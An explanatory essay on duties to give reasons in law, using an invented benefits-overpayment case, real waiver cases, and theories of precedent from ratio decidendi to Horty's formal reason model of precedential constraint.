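# Duties to give reasons in courts and administration as models of justification without a code

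## What does it take to justify a decision that no rule dictates?

A duty to give reasons legally requires a court or public authority to state the reasons for its decisions. European Union law places this duty on EU institutions, and US courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave for it. Judges in common-law countries such as England set out their reasoning at length. Giving reasons matters most where there is no code, meaning a set of rules complete enough to dictate the outcome of every case it covers. Without a code, someone has to weigh the features of the case and make a judgment-based decision, and the stated reasons are often the only part of that process others can see.

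An invented but ordinary statute allows a benefits office to recover money it has paid out by mistake, and allows an official to waive recovery "where recovery would be unfair". The office has overpaid one claimant £6,000 over eighteen months because a clerk misread the form on which she declared a small pension. She filled in the form correctly, and when she once telephoned to check the amount, a member of staff told her it was right. She spent the money on rent and food. She now has a low but steady wage and £2,000 in savings. Four months before the payments stopped, the office sent her a leaflet from which a careful reader could have worked out the error.

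The official has to decide whether the recipient must repay the money. The recipient's honesty, the office's mistake and the strain of repayment favour waiver, while the savings, the leaflet and the public's claim to its money favour recovery. Lawyers use the word "factor" for a legally relevant fact that favours one side. The statute contains no list of factors and no method for weighing them.

### Trying to write the code

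An agency can try to remove the difficulty by writing the missing rules itself, as the US Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, has done. By statute, it may not recover an overpayment from a person who was without fault if recovery would defeat the purpose of the benefits or "be against equity and good conscience". A 1988 regulation, the Social Security Administration's *Against equity and good conscience; defined*, limits the second phrase to people who gave up a valuable right or changed position for the worse in reliance on the payment or a notice of it, and people who lived in a separate household from the overpaid person and never received the money. The person's finances are irrelevant to this test. The regulation gives four examples, including a widow who put her daughter in private school in reliance on the benefits.

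Gary Quinlivan's case fit none of the three definitions on the list. He was in prison when Congress ended disability payments to imprisoned felons in 1980, and the agency went on paying him until 1982, a net overpayment of $4,601.40. He did not know about the change, and when a booklet made him suspect a problem, he wrote to the agency himself. By the time the agency ruled on his case in 1987, he had left prison and spent his savings on clothes, a used truck and daily expenses. In *Quinlivan v. Sullivan* (1990), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour. It held that the statutory phrase called for a broad concept of fairness applied to the facts of each case, which three narrow definitions could not exhaust. It also rejected waiving every debt of a person without fault, because the statute treats absence of fault as only the first requirement.

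The Social Security Administration's *AR 92-5(9)* (1992) then instructed adjudicators in those states to consider the claimant's impairment, income and assets, among other factors. That list is open-ended and has no weights, so adjudicators still have to decide. The agency's general policy kept the closed list, which has grown. According to the staff manual, the Social Security Administration's *Against Equity and Good Conscience* (2024), losing a gym membership does not leave a person worse off, whereas signing a more expensive lease may. Such additions settle many cases, but adjudicators must still use judgment where the manual says only "may", and no number of additions guarantees that the listed outcome is fair.

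Suppose the official in the invented case writes, "Refused. Recovery did not seem unfair." The claimant cannot tell whether the official believed her about the telephone call, or whether the leaflet or the savings decided the matter. A real British case shows how fuller reasons help a court review a decision. The Public Law Project acted for the claimant, K, and its *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023) describes her as a working single mother who cared for two disabled adult sons. The Department for Work and Pensions overpaid her £8,623.20 after its staff repeatedly assured her that her benefit was correct. It refused three times to waive the debt, saying that her medical and financial evidence was insufficient. From those reasons, the High Court judge could see that none of the refusals had properly considered how the overpayment arose or whether K had acted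 in good faith, and she held all three unlawful.

### Particularism and the worry about checking

Moral philosophers also disagree about whether a sound verdict needs a general principle behind it. Generalists hold that rational moral judgment depends on a suitable supply of principles, and particularists deny this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy, the view's best-known defender, rests much of the case for it on the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature that counts for an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another.

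Whether spending an overpayment supports waiver depends on the circumstances. A claimant who spent the money on rent in good faith has a reason for waiver that she would lack if it were still in the bank, but the spending counts against a claimant who discovered the mistake and rushed to spend the money before the office could reclaim it. Quinlivan knew that the agency wanted the money back when he spent it, but he could not qualify for state assistance until he had run down his savings, and the court did not hold the spending against him.

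Generalists can answer by building the exceptions into the principle. Dancy objects that the added clauses are mostly not reasons but conditions under which something else is a reason, and he sees no need for every reason to carry such a guarantee. Other generalists accept holism but deny that particularism follows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports, they point out that the ways in which context switches a reason on or off may form a pattern that someone could write down. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, describes a kind of generalism that still requires judgment. On this view, derived from the philosopher W. D. Ross, each of several principles always counts on the same side, but the principles have no fixed order of priority, so somebody has to judge which matters more when they conflict. The official therefore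 faces a hard choice whichever school is right.

Particularism, however, makes it less clear how to check a verdict, because a critic can no longer ask whether the principle behind it is sound and covers the case. Any two cases differ somehow, so a decider who wants to favour a friend or make an exception for himself can always find a difference to cite. Dancy concedes the danger of such special pleading and says that the only real remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. Generalists find that unrealistic, given human nature. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that society relies on public trust, transparency and stable expectations, and that it is hard to see how these would survive without shared principles.

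Particularists hold that a person can defend a verdict by pointing to a simpler case in which a feature plainly mattered, and inviting the other person to see that it matters in the harder one too. On Dancy's view, the comparison shows how things might well be in the new case, never how they must be. The philosopher Stephen Darwall doubts that this is enough, and argues that people can hold one another to account only through principles they can state in public. Particularists reply that the reasons present in the particular case are enough. Law is relevant to this dispute because judges and officials regularly have to defend verdicts that no rule dictates to strangers, some of whom have the power to overturn them.

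### Justifying, reviewing and making law

An explanation of a decision is an account of how it came about, whether or not it was acceptable. A justification consists of considerations offered to show that it is acceptable. If an official refused the claimant because a manager wanted fewer waivers that month, that explains the refusal but does not justify it. The official might instead cite her savings and the leaflet in the refusal letter. These are respectable grounds, but they do not explain the refusal if the official thought of them only when writing the letter. "It did not seem unfair" is at best part of an explanation, since it reports a reaction and offers nothing to support it. In *Record Sufficiency*, a study of what the record of a decision must contain, Brandes (2026) adds a distinction from administrative law between giving adequate reasons and deciding correctly, since an authority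 can make a good decision and explain it badly.

How far anyone may reopen the decision depends on whether the law provides an appeal on the merits or only review. In a merits appeal, a tribunal can decide for itself whether recovery would be unfair. A reviewing court considers only whether the official reached the decision lawfully and rationally.

The difference counted against IL, a former university lecturer with multiple sclerosis. He declared his pension when he claimed benefit, but the department still overpaid him by £8,835.87. A first-tier tribunal considered his illness, his two young children and deductions of £200 a month, and ruled that the department could not recover the money. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in *The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL* (2025) because the statute let the lower tribunal decide the size of the debt but not whether to collect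 it. Someone in IL's position who objects to a refusal to waive the debt has to seek judicial review, as K did.

The boundary is not always clear in practice. In *Quinlivan*, the appeals court was reviewing for legal error and lack of evidence, but it ended by holding, on its own assessment of the facts, that repayment would be unfair. Lawyers have also disagreed about the effect of the judgment in K's case. The department's counsel later said the judge had left the department to decide again. Public Law Project understood her to have gone further, because she also found that recovery would breach the expectation that the official assurances had given K.

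The official applies a statute, which has a fixed text, so everyone is interpreting the same word, "unfair", whatever it turns out to cover. Common law, which courts build up through their decisions in individual cases, has no such text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that judges rarely formulate the rule of their own case, and that even an explicit formulation does not bind later courts word for word. Lawyers have to extract the ratio decidendi, the part of the reasoning that the outcome depends on and that binds later courts. The two kinds of law mix once a court has ruled on what "unfair" includes, because the next official then has both the statute's word and the court's reasoning to work from.

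### What reasons are supposed to do

Defenders of reason-giving credit it with several jobs, and it may do some of them better than others.

- Reasons tell the loser whether to challenge. Under the Social Security Administration's *When waiver may be applied and how to process the request*, a claimant receives a written decision with findings of fact, conclusions and notice of the right to appeal. A claimant who learns that the official disbelieved her about a telephone call knows what evidence to look for. How well this works depends on how much authorities must explain, which European and Commonwealth courts have had to settle, and on whether people can contest a decision that comes with no reasons at all.

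- Reasons let a reviewer check a decision without taking it over. US law puts this to the test by asking what an agency must say for its decision to survive review, and whether it may improve on its reasons once someone has sued.

- Reasons discipline the decider. An official who has to write down why this claimant must pay may notice, before the letter goes out, that the argument is thin. The claim loses much of its force if written reasons do not report what decided the case.

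- Reasons guide later cases. Williams, in *Overpayment Recovery Guide*, a post on a forum for welfare advisers, quotes a 2005 Court of Appeal judgment on the recovery of overpayments. The court required officials to use their discretion consistently from case to case and yet adapt it to the facts of each. To see whether both are possible, one has to know what in a past judgment binds later courts, how stated reasons can bind without a complete rule, and whether giving a reason commits the decider to a general rule after all.

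- Reasons show respect to the person affected, by treating her as someone to whom the authority must answer. Darwall finds this respect in the practice of accountability itself. The claim comes under most strain when an AI system makes the decision or drafts the letter. It then matters what the law demands of the authority, and whether the system's judgment can be contestable, so that the claimant can identify a fault in it and ask someone with power to correct it.

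## What in a past judgment binds later courts?

The Social Security Administration had to turn the judgment in Gary Quinlivan's case into guidance for other claims, and common-law courts do something similar whenever a lawyer cites an earlier judgment. Under their doctrine of precedent, or stare decisis (standing by things decided), a lower court must follow the decisions of the courts above it, even those it thinks wrong. Only certain courts may overrule a decision and so end its binding force. The duty to follow a decision applies only when the new case is the same as the old one in the relevant respects. Since no two cases are identical, whether the earlier decision binds depends on which respects are relevant.

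### The parts of a judgment

A judgment creates a precedent only when the court had to settle a question of law. Most judgments create none, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides a judgment that creates a precedent into five parts: the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling on the issue, and the result. All five appear in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court for civil cases.

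According to Lord Macmillan, one of the judges in her case, May Donoghue went to a café in Paisley with a friend on an August evening in 1928, and the friend ordered her ice cream and a bottle of ginger beer. Donoghue alleged that the bottle contained a decomposed snail, which nobody could have seen until she had drunk most of it, and that she suffered shock and severe gastro-enteritis. Her friend had bought the drink, so Donoghue had no contract to sue on and sued the manufacturer for negligence.

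The issue was whether a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a consumer in her position. Lord Atkin looked for what the earlier negligence cases had in common, and pointed out that without such a duty she would have no remedy against anyone. The majority ruled that the manufacturer did owe her a duty, so she won the appeal and the case went back to the Scottish court for trial. One of the parties died before the trial, so no court ever decided whether there was a snail. Lücke (1989) explains in *Ratio Decidendi* that this makes no difference to the precedent, which depends on the facts the judges assumed.

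The ratio decidendi, which American lawyers call the holding, normally corresponds to the ruling. Any other statement of law in the judgment is obiter dictum, something said by the way, which may persuade a later court but does not bind it. Courts drew this distinction at least as early as 1673, when Chief Justice Vaughan said that an opinion given in court was not a judicial opinion if the judgment could have stood without it.

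### How general was the ruling in *Donoghue*?

Lord Atkin began with a narrow question about the manufacturer of "an article of drink". His examples soon included poisoned food, ointment, soap and cleaning powder. His closing proposition covers any "products" that a manufacturer sells in a form meant to reach the consumer with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way. The judgment also contains the much broader neighbour principle, under which people must take reasonable care not to injure anyone they should foresee being closely and directly affected by their acts.

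Later claimants' prospects depend on which of these the court laid down. A ruling about ginger beer would not help someone poisoned by tinned meat. A ruling about food and drink would not help someone burned by hair dye, and one about manufactured products would not help a pedestrian hit by a careless driver. The neighbour principle could help all of them. Donoghue's ginger beer was a drink, a consumable, an article for human use and a thing that could injure if carelessly made, so the facts alone cannot settle which rule the court laid down. The Australian jurist Julius Stone showed how quickly the possible rules multiply when a ruling has several elements. If a lawyer can describe the defendant, the object, the harm and the chance of inspection at four levels of generality each, the case yields 256 candidate rules.

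The judges in *Donoghue* had the same trouble with earlier cases. In *Winterbottom v Wright*, a man injured when a badly built carriage broke down had lost his claim because he had no part in its manufacture or sale. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting in the House of Lords, read the decision as protecting manufacturers of every kind of article, since there was "nothing in the character of a coach to place it in a special category". Lord Atkin thought that the claimants who had lost such cases had a much more remote relation to the defendant than Donoghue did.

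The reasoning in a judgment helps determine which later cases it governs. In Donoghue v Stevenson, Lord Atkin relied on the fact that nobody could inspect the drink before Donoghue consumed it. That reason applies equally to a sealed tin of meat, so limiting the decision to ginger beer would be arbitrary. It may not apply to a car, which a buyer can examine, and Lord Atkin left that question open when discussing an American case about one. He also warned against "stating propositions of law in wider terms than is necessary", which makes it harder to treat his neighbour principle as the ratio. Later courts nevertheless made that principle a starting point for the whole law of negligence.

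In *The Holding-Dicta Spectrum*, Michaels (2017) proposes that the broader a proposition is, the less it constrains later courts, rather than looking for a single correct level of generality. The proposition about manufacturers would then constrain a court more than the neighbour principle would. This fits Lord Atkin's warning well, but a lower court that dislikes the proposition still has to know whether it may disregard it.

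### Wambaugh's test

*Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, examines four reasons for not simply applying the rule that the judge announced: the opinion may contain no rule, the rule may be too wide, it may be too narrow, or several appeal judges may have given unrelated rules. An extreme case is *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), in which the whole judgment was "There must be judgment for the defendants." Lücke notes that generations of lawyers have still debated its effect as a precedent.

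In the 1890s, the American law professor Eugene Wambaugh proposed a test for whether a proposition is part of the ratio. The lawyer states the proposition, reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could still have reached the same decision. If it could, the proposition is a dictum. Suppose a judge in *Donoghue* had remarked that café owners must keep their kitchens clean. Reversing that remark would not stop Donoghue from winning against the manufacturer, but she would lose if the court had held that manufacturers owe consumers no duty.

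The test fails when a court gives two sufficient grounds for one decision. A judge might admit a witness's report of what someone else said because it is not hearsay, and add that it would fall within an exception even if it were. If either ground were reversed, the other would still support the decision, so the test treats both as dicta and leaves the decision with no binding ground. The Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* reports that courts have generally treated each ground as binding. McAllister's *Dicta Redefined* (2011) counts alternative grounds as dicta. It quotes a definition by the law professors Abramowicz and Stearns that avoids the problem by allowing a decision several "paths of reasoning" and counting what the court decided along each as part of the holding.

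Wambaugh's test also cannot find the right level of generality. If "manufacturers of drinks owe consumers a duty" becomes "manufacturers of drinks owe consumers no duty", Donoghue loses. She also loses if manufacturers of any product owe no duty, or if nobody owes a duty to a neighbour. The narrow, middle and broad versions therefore all pass. If the lawyer reverses them more cautiously, to "not every manufacturer owes a duty", they all fail, because this manufacturer might still owe one.

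American courts disagree about what "necessary to a decision" means. Tyler's *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* finds four meanings in recent Supreme Court cases alone. Some courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which decided Quinlivan's case, have dropped the requirement and treat any express ruling on an issue in the case as binding. In *National Labor Relations Board v Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the president may fill certain vacancies during a recess in the middle of a Senate session, but that a three-day recess is too short. The first ruling made no difference to the outcome, so it is a dictum on the usual view and a holding on the Ninth Circuit's.

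Tyler compared the Ninth Circuit's decisions before and after the change and found that the court became more likely to follow its own precedents when the parties disputed what was a holding. The change may also lead judges to decide issues they could have left alone. Dicta can become law even without a change of doctrine. McAllister describes a Supreme Court ruling that an anonymous telephone tip does not by itself justify a police search for a gun. The Court added that an extreme public danger might justify such a search, and lower courts consistently treated that remark as law.

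### Goodhart's material facts

The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart argued in 1930 that lawyers should find the principle of a case in the facts the judge treated as material and the decision based on them, not in the judge's statement of the rule. His example was *Hambrook v Stokes*, in which a mother died of shock after seeing a careless driver's accident endanger her child, and her husband recovered damages. If the judge treated it as immaterial that she was the child's mother, the family of an unrelated bystander could recover too. Goodhart concluded that judges make law by choosing the material facts.

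The trouble is that a material fact can be described in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongly giving that property away. A court orders the recipient to return it and treats the fact that she did not pay as material. It may have mattered that she gave nothing at all, in which case a token payment would have let her keep the property, or that she gave less than a reasonable price, or less than the trustee could have got on the open market. All three descriptions are true, so a lawyer has to go back to the court's reasoning to choose among them, which the test was meant to make unnecessary.

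Lücke finds a further ambiguity in the word "material". In *Barwick v English Joint Stock Bank* (1867), an employee committed a fraud to benefit his employer, and the judge included that benefit in his statement of when employers are liable. The House of Lords later held an employer liable for a fraud that an employee had committed for his own benefit. The benefit to the employer was material to justifying the decision in *Barwick*, because it made liability easier to defend, but it was not material to the eventual rule, which applies without it.

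Lücke therefore keeps Goodhart's emphasis on facts but limits how far they can bind a court. A precedent binds a lower court only if the new case is factually similar and at least as strong as the earlier one. A decision in favour of a bystander would have to extend to a mother, but a decision in favour of a mother need not extend to a bystander, even if the judge said that motherhood was immaterial. This test settles some cases, but in others the court must judge whether the new claim is as strong.

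Some American courts go further and treat only the facts and outcome of a past case as its holding. Tyler imagines a law against vehicles in a park. A court acquits a tricycle rider because it reasons that human-powered machines are not vehicles. A later court can convict a cyclist and still respect the acquittal by inventing another justification for it, such as that the legislature never had tricycles in mind. On this approach, the first court's reason does not protect the cyclist.

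### How a court distinguishes a precedent

Even when everyone agrees on the ratio, a later court may decline to follow it by distinguishing the case. In the trust example, the beneficiary relied on three facts: the recipient had received trust property, the transfer was in breach of trust, and she had not paid. The recipient answered that the trustee had good title and the legal power to transfer the property, and that she had acted in good faith. The court held that the beneficiary's three facts entitled him to the property, and those facts form the ratio.

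In a later case, another recipient has received trust property in breach of trust without paying for it, so the ratio covers her. But she has relied on the gift by using the property as security for a loan. The court may hold that someone who has relied on the transfer to her disadvantage can keep the property, leaving the beneficiary to claim its value from the trustee. The earlier decision stands, and recipients who have not relied on the gift must still return the property.

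The encyclopedia identifies two formal limits on this power. The later court must keep every factor in the earlier ratio when it formulates its own, so it can only add conditions. Its new ruling must also still support the result in the earlier case. The court could not, for example, hold that recipients who act in good faith may keep the property, because the first recipient acted in good faith and lost.

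These limits are loose. Every court may distinguish, even one with no power to overrule. The English Court of Appeal could not overrule the House of Lords, but it could decline to apply a House of Lords ruling to new facts. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for the same thing, and claims to be consistent because one of them has a missing tooth. The two formal limits do not rule out such a distinction. Particularists face the same worry about special pleading, and a theory of precedent has to explain why the loan is a good reason for a different result and the tooth is not.

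### Precedent as rule, principle or balance of reasons

Joseph Raz, Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer hold that courts lay down rules. On this view, the first trust case created a rule that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying must return it. The best argument for the view is that it explains the difference between ratio and dicta, since the ratio is the rule and the rest is commentary. Rules also let people predict what courts will do, which is a large part of the purpose of precedent. Schauer also connects rules with reason-giving, arguing that a reason applies beyond the case it is given for.

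Distinguishing is harder to explain on the view that precedents lay down rules. Raz treats it as a limited power to amend the rule, much as a legislature might add an exception to a statute. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that common lawyers do not think the law changes when a court distinguishes a case. They think the law had unstated exceptions all along. It is also unclear why a lower court should have any power to amend a higher court's rule. Schauer suggests a presumption against distinguishing, but judges do not usually act as if they had to overcome one.

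Ronald Dworkin and others hold that the principles behind past decisions bind later courts. On one version, a court must apply the principles that best fit and justify the whole body of past results. This view fits the way judges write, since they give pages of justification and take little care over the exact wording of a rule. It also makes distinguishing seem natural. If the first trust decision was justified because the recipient would lose only a windfall, that justification is weaker for a later recipient who has borrowed against the property, so the court need not extend the decision to her.

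But a court may also distinguish a precedent when the original justification applies in full and something new outweighs it. The principles view also has trouble explaining why courts must follow or distinguish a precedent only in cases that fall within its ratio. In other cases, the precedent is only an analogy, and a court may refuse to extend it. English law long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century many regarded this doctrine as objectionable, and nobody proposed extending it to unmarried couples living together. If the justification for a precedent were itself binding, courts could not so easily have confined the doctrine to married couples.

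Grant Lamond, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on precedent, defends a third view in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005). Its abstract describes a precedent as a decision on the balance of reasons in the case before the court, which later courts must treat as correct. The ratio identifies the factors that the court found sufficient for its result despite the opposing factors. On this view, the first trust court decided that breach of trust and the absence of payment outweighed the recipient's good faith and the trustee's power to transfer. It did not decide whether they also outweigh reliance by the recipient, because the case involved none.

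The power to distinguish follows from this. The second court may give weight to the loan because the first court never weighed it, but it may not reopen the question of good faith. Lamond's account also explains why judges describe so many facts that do not appear in the ratio. Those facts show what the winning factors outweighed. Of the three views, this one gives stated reasons the most definite role, since they record which considerations prevailed over which. The philosopher John Horty has built a formal model on the same idea.

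### Does a court that can distinguish have to obey?

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin deny that there is any stable position between following a rule and deciding afresh. If the second trust court must apply the first court's rule, the recipient loses the case regardless of what she has borrowed. If the court may instead exempt her whenever it thinks reliance a good enough reason, it is acting on its own opinion of the merits, and the precedent does not seem to constrain it. Alexander and Sherwin choose the rule. Stevens reports that they admit their account has no room for distinguishing, and that they think this a small drawback because the alternative cannot show that precedent constrains anyone. It is a considerable drawback in a theory of common law, because common-law judges routinely distinguish cases.

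Lamond's account avoids this problem because a court can be free to consider new factors without being free to reconsider old ones. A judge who would always have let honest recipients keep trust property must now accept the precedent's ruling that good faith was not enough. When the loan comes up, part of the weighing has already been done. Stevens similarly holds that a precedent constrains a judge if it adds or removes reasons in her deliberation, even if she would have reached the same decision without it.

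A harder problem is a judge who thinks the precedent was wrong and might try to avoid it because the first case concerned jewellery and the new one concerns land. Lamond replies that she must ask whether this difference makes the case against the earlier result stronger than it was for the first recipient. A recipient's reliance on the gift plainly would, but the fact that the gift is land would not, unless land is special in this context. Otherwise, she must follow the precedent even though she dislikes it. The same answer applies to the example of the missing tooth.

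Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. The judge has to compare the new facts with a decision she already thinks was wrong. Lamond's test works where a new fact clearly strengthens one side, since a judge can see that a loan helps the recipient's case without agreeing that the first recipient deserved to lose. The test is less restrictive where the new fact helps only a little, because a judge who thinks the first recipient should have won needs very little to decide for the new one, and the test does not specify how much is enough.

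McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that Lamond misdescribes Raz's theory and that the core of Lamond's own theory is no real alternative to it, because at their core the two theories permit and forbid the same decisions. The trust cases show how this could be so. Under Raz's theory, a court may narrow the rule only if the narrowed rule still produces the result of the first case, so it cannot make an exception for good faith, which was present in that case. Lamond's theory forbids the same exception because the first court already weighed good faith and found it insufficient. Both theories allow an exception for reliance.

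McBride adds that Lamond needs contestable assumptions to reach results that Raz reaches without them, and that the one part of Lamond's theory that goes further, its account of how legal doctrine develops, is mistaken. If the equivalence holds, Lamond has not shown that courts have a freedom that rules would deny them. He may still better explain why the limits on distinguishing fall where they do, since two theories can allow the same decisions for different reasons. Stevens also classes Lamond as a rule theorist, arguing that the factors in Lamond's ratio work as the conditions of a defeasible rule, which gives way to a strong enough opposing reason. Such a rule does not have to list its exceptions in advance, unlike the strict rules that Alexander and Sherwin want.

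## How can stated reasons bind without a complete rule?

John Horty starts from Lamond's idea that a court settles a balance of reasons, and makes it exact enough for a lawyer to check a decision by hand. In his formal account, the reason model, a court must keep its decisions consistent with the ranking of reasons revealed by earlier ones. Horty (2025) sets out the model at length in *The Logic of Precedent* and applies it to common law and to open-textured words, whose meaning leaves room for doubt in new cases, as "unfair" does in the invented overpayment statute.

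### The parts of the model

Suppose that a tribunal hears appeals from officials who refuse waiver under that statute, and that its decisions bind later tribunals. The model describes each dispute as a set of factors. Four are enough for a start:

- w1: the office made the mistake (favours waiver)
- w2: the claimant spent the money on necessities (favours waiver)
- r1: the claimant could have noticed the mistake (favours recovery)
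- r2: the claimant has savings (favours recovery)

A decided case consists of its facts, its reason and its outcome. The facts are all the factors present. The reason is the set of factors the tribunal cited for its result. These factors must have been present and must favour the winning side, but they need not include every factor that helped the winner.

In Case A, the facts are w1, w2 and r1. The tribunal waives the debt because the office made the mistake (w1), even though the claimant could have noticed it (r1). By citing w1 alone, the tribunal ranks w1 above r1.

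Mullins (2026) gives the general definition in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. Let R be the set of factors the tribunal cited as its reason, and L the set of all factors on the losing side. The decision ranks a set of factors V above an opposing set U exactly when V includes every factor in R (R ⊆ V) and U includes only factors in L (U ⊆ L). The first condition assumes that extra support never weakens a reason, so Case A also ranks w1 and w2 together above r1. The second condition follows from the tribunal's finding that its reason was sufficient against everything the loser had, and therefore against any part of it.

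Case A settles very little beyond this. It does not establish whether w2 alone outweighs r1, because the tribunal did not rely on w2, or how any reason weighs against savings, because the claimant had none.

A case base is a collection of decided cases, and its ranking combines the rankings from all of them. A case base is inconsistent if one case ranks U above V and another ranks V above U. A new decision is permissible if adding it, with its reason, to a consistent case base keeps the case base consistent. Under the model, a tribunal must reach an outcome when every permissible decision on the facts reaches it.

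### Three overpayments

In Case C, the only factors are w1 and r1. To refuse waiver, a tribunal would have to cite r1, since no other factor favours recovery. That would rank r1 above w1, which contradicts Case A, so the tribunal must waive the debt.

On the rival result model, only the facts and outcome of an earlier case bind, not the reasons its court stated. Case A requires waiver only in a case at least as strong for the claimant, meaning one with every waiver factor in Case A and no recovery factor that Case A lacked. Case C lacks w2, so the tribunal may decide either way. The result model is close to Lücke's test of whether the new case is at least as strong as the old one, and Mullins links it to Goodhart's view that the material facts determine the precedent. The two models disagree about Case C only because the tribunal in Case A chose to cite w1 but not w2.

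Case B has w1, r1 and r2. The tribunal may not refuse waiver because the claimant could have noticed the mistake (r1), since that would rank r1 above w1, contrary to Case A. It may refuse because she has savings (r2), since nothing in Case A contradicts ranking r2 above w1. It may also waive the debt, because Case A does not require it to give savings any particular weight.

| Case | For waiver | For recovery | Reason model | Result model |
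|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (decided) | w1, w2 | r1 | Waived, citing w1 | Waived |
| C | w1 | r1 | Must waive | Open |
| B | w1 | r1, r2 | May waive; may refuse if the reason includes r2 | Open |

Two tribunals could therefore refuse waiver in Case B on identical facts, and only the one that mentioned the savings would have respected the precedent. On the result model, the difference between their reasons would not matter.

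A refusal in Case B that cites r2 also adds to the law. If the only factors in a later case are the office's mistake and the claimant's savings, the claimant must repay. If she also spent the money on necessities, the question is open, because that factor was absent from Case B. Had the tribunal cited r1 and r2 together, it would have settled less, because it would not have ranked savings alone above the office's mistake.

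Mullins points out that the more factors a court includes in its reason, the fewer later cases that reason controls. A cautious tribunal that recites every fact in the winner's favour therefore leaves later courts freer than one that names a single decisive fact. Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, reports Horty's proof that in the limiting case, where every court cites all the factors on the winning side, the reason model and the result model require the same decisions.

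Prakken also proves that one can tell whether a decision is required without compiling the whole ranking. In a consistent case base, it is enough to find one precedent with the desired outcome, provided that the new case contains every factor the earlier court cited and no opposing factor that was absent from the earlier case. The claimant in Case C can therefore win by citing Case A, however many other decisions there are.

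Most disputes have more than four factors, which makes precedents easy to avoid. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a field of law with 26 factors, which allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations. On the result model, a lawyer can almost always find some difference between a new case and any precedent. The reason model reduces this problem but, according to the paper, is far from removing it. The paper proposes dividing each case into issues and applying precedents to one issue at a time. No point in its tree of issues depends on more than five items, so at most 32 decisions would settle any of them, and fewer than 150 would settle the whole tree even on the result model.

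The paper mentions welfare benefits as a promising field because application forms already record the facts in a standard way. A tribunal with a fully settled tree would have something close to a code for the factors on the form, but it would still have to use judgment when a claimant raised a fact the form did not cover.

### Rankings and rules with exceptions

Case A can also be read as laying down the rule "waive the debt if the office made the mistake". Under Raz's limits on narrowing a rule, the tribunal in Case B could add "unless the claimant has savings" but not "unless the claimant could have noticed", because the claimant in Case A won even though they could have noticed the mistake. The reason model permits and forbids the same decisions as this rule-based reading.

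*Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (Horty 2015) shows that a court that keeps the ranking of reasons consistent with earlier cases can reach exactly the same decisions as a court that modifies earlier rules, provided the second court only narrows those rules and preserves past results. This explains why courts should change rules only within those two limits, which can otherwise look arbitrary. A court has to observe them to leave the earlier ranking intact.

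The result also explains how a reason can bind before anyone has written a complete rule. "Waive if the office made the mistake" controls Case C even though no tribunal has yet considered savings, illness or a dishonest claimant. Each of those can become an exception when it arises. But the reason-based and rule-based descriptions permit the same decisions, so their equivalence does not prove that courts work with reasons rather than rules. Horty prefers to think of courts as building a shared ranking piece by piece, in response to particular circumstances. This is a view about how best to understand their work, which a defender of rules can reject while accepting the theorem.

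Whether the two models match also depends on how the later court narrows the rule. In Case C, a tribunal that wants to refuse waiver might rewrite the rule as "waive if the office made the mistake and the claimant spent the money on necessities". This only adds a condition, and the claimant in Case A satisfied it, so the new rule stays within both limits as Raz states them. Yet the tribunal could then refuse waiver in Case C, which is forbidden under the reason model. The models match only if the later court narrows the rule by making an exception for its own reason, such as the savings in Case B, and not by turning an unused fact from the old case into a condition.

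### Rewriting the earlier court's reason

Courts do sometimes narrow precedents in that second way. The old doctrine of common employment prevented employees from holding their employer liable for injuries caused by fellow employees. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the earlier cases as confined to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity. Mullins calls this practice restrictive reinterpretation. A later court replaces the reason the earlier court clearly gave with a longer one, using facts that were present in the earlier case but that the earlier court did not rely on.

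A court may not add a fact that was absent from the earlier case, and it may not change that case's outcome. But if it may add w2 to the reason in Case A, it need not waive the debt in Case C. It can then do the same to every other precedent, until each reason includes all the factors that favoured the winner. Mullins proves that the reason model then collapses into the result model, which means it makes no difference that the tribunal in Case A singled out w1.

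A defender of the reason model could try to argue that the tribunal in Case C distinguished Case A in the ordinary way, by treating the absence of w2 (this claimant did not spend the money on necessities) as a factor for recovery. Sometimes that makes sense, since money still in the bank is a good reason to ask for it back. Mullins doubts that it always works. If a company bribes a rival's employee to obtain a trade secret, the bribe helps the rival's claim, but the absence of a bribe does not help the company. Information may also be missing, and a file that doesn't record how the claimant spent the money does not show that she spent it on luxuries. Prakken reports that Horty suggests deciding separately for each factor whether its absence counts for the other side.

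Mullins bases his defence on how the two practices affect the ranking. A tribunal that distinguishes Case A by citing savings adds a new ranking and leaves the old one in place, whereas a tribunal that rewrites the reason in Case A deletes the ranking of w1 above r1. The earlier tribunal had authority only over the facts before it, so a later tribunal can consider a new fact without undoing any of the earlier decision, but it undoes part of that decision if it rewrites the reason.

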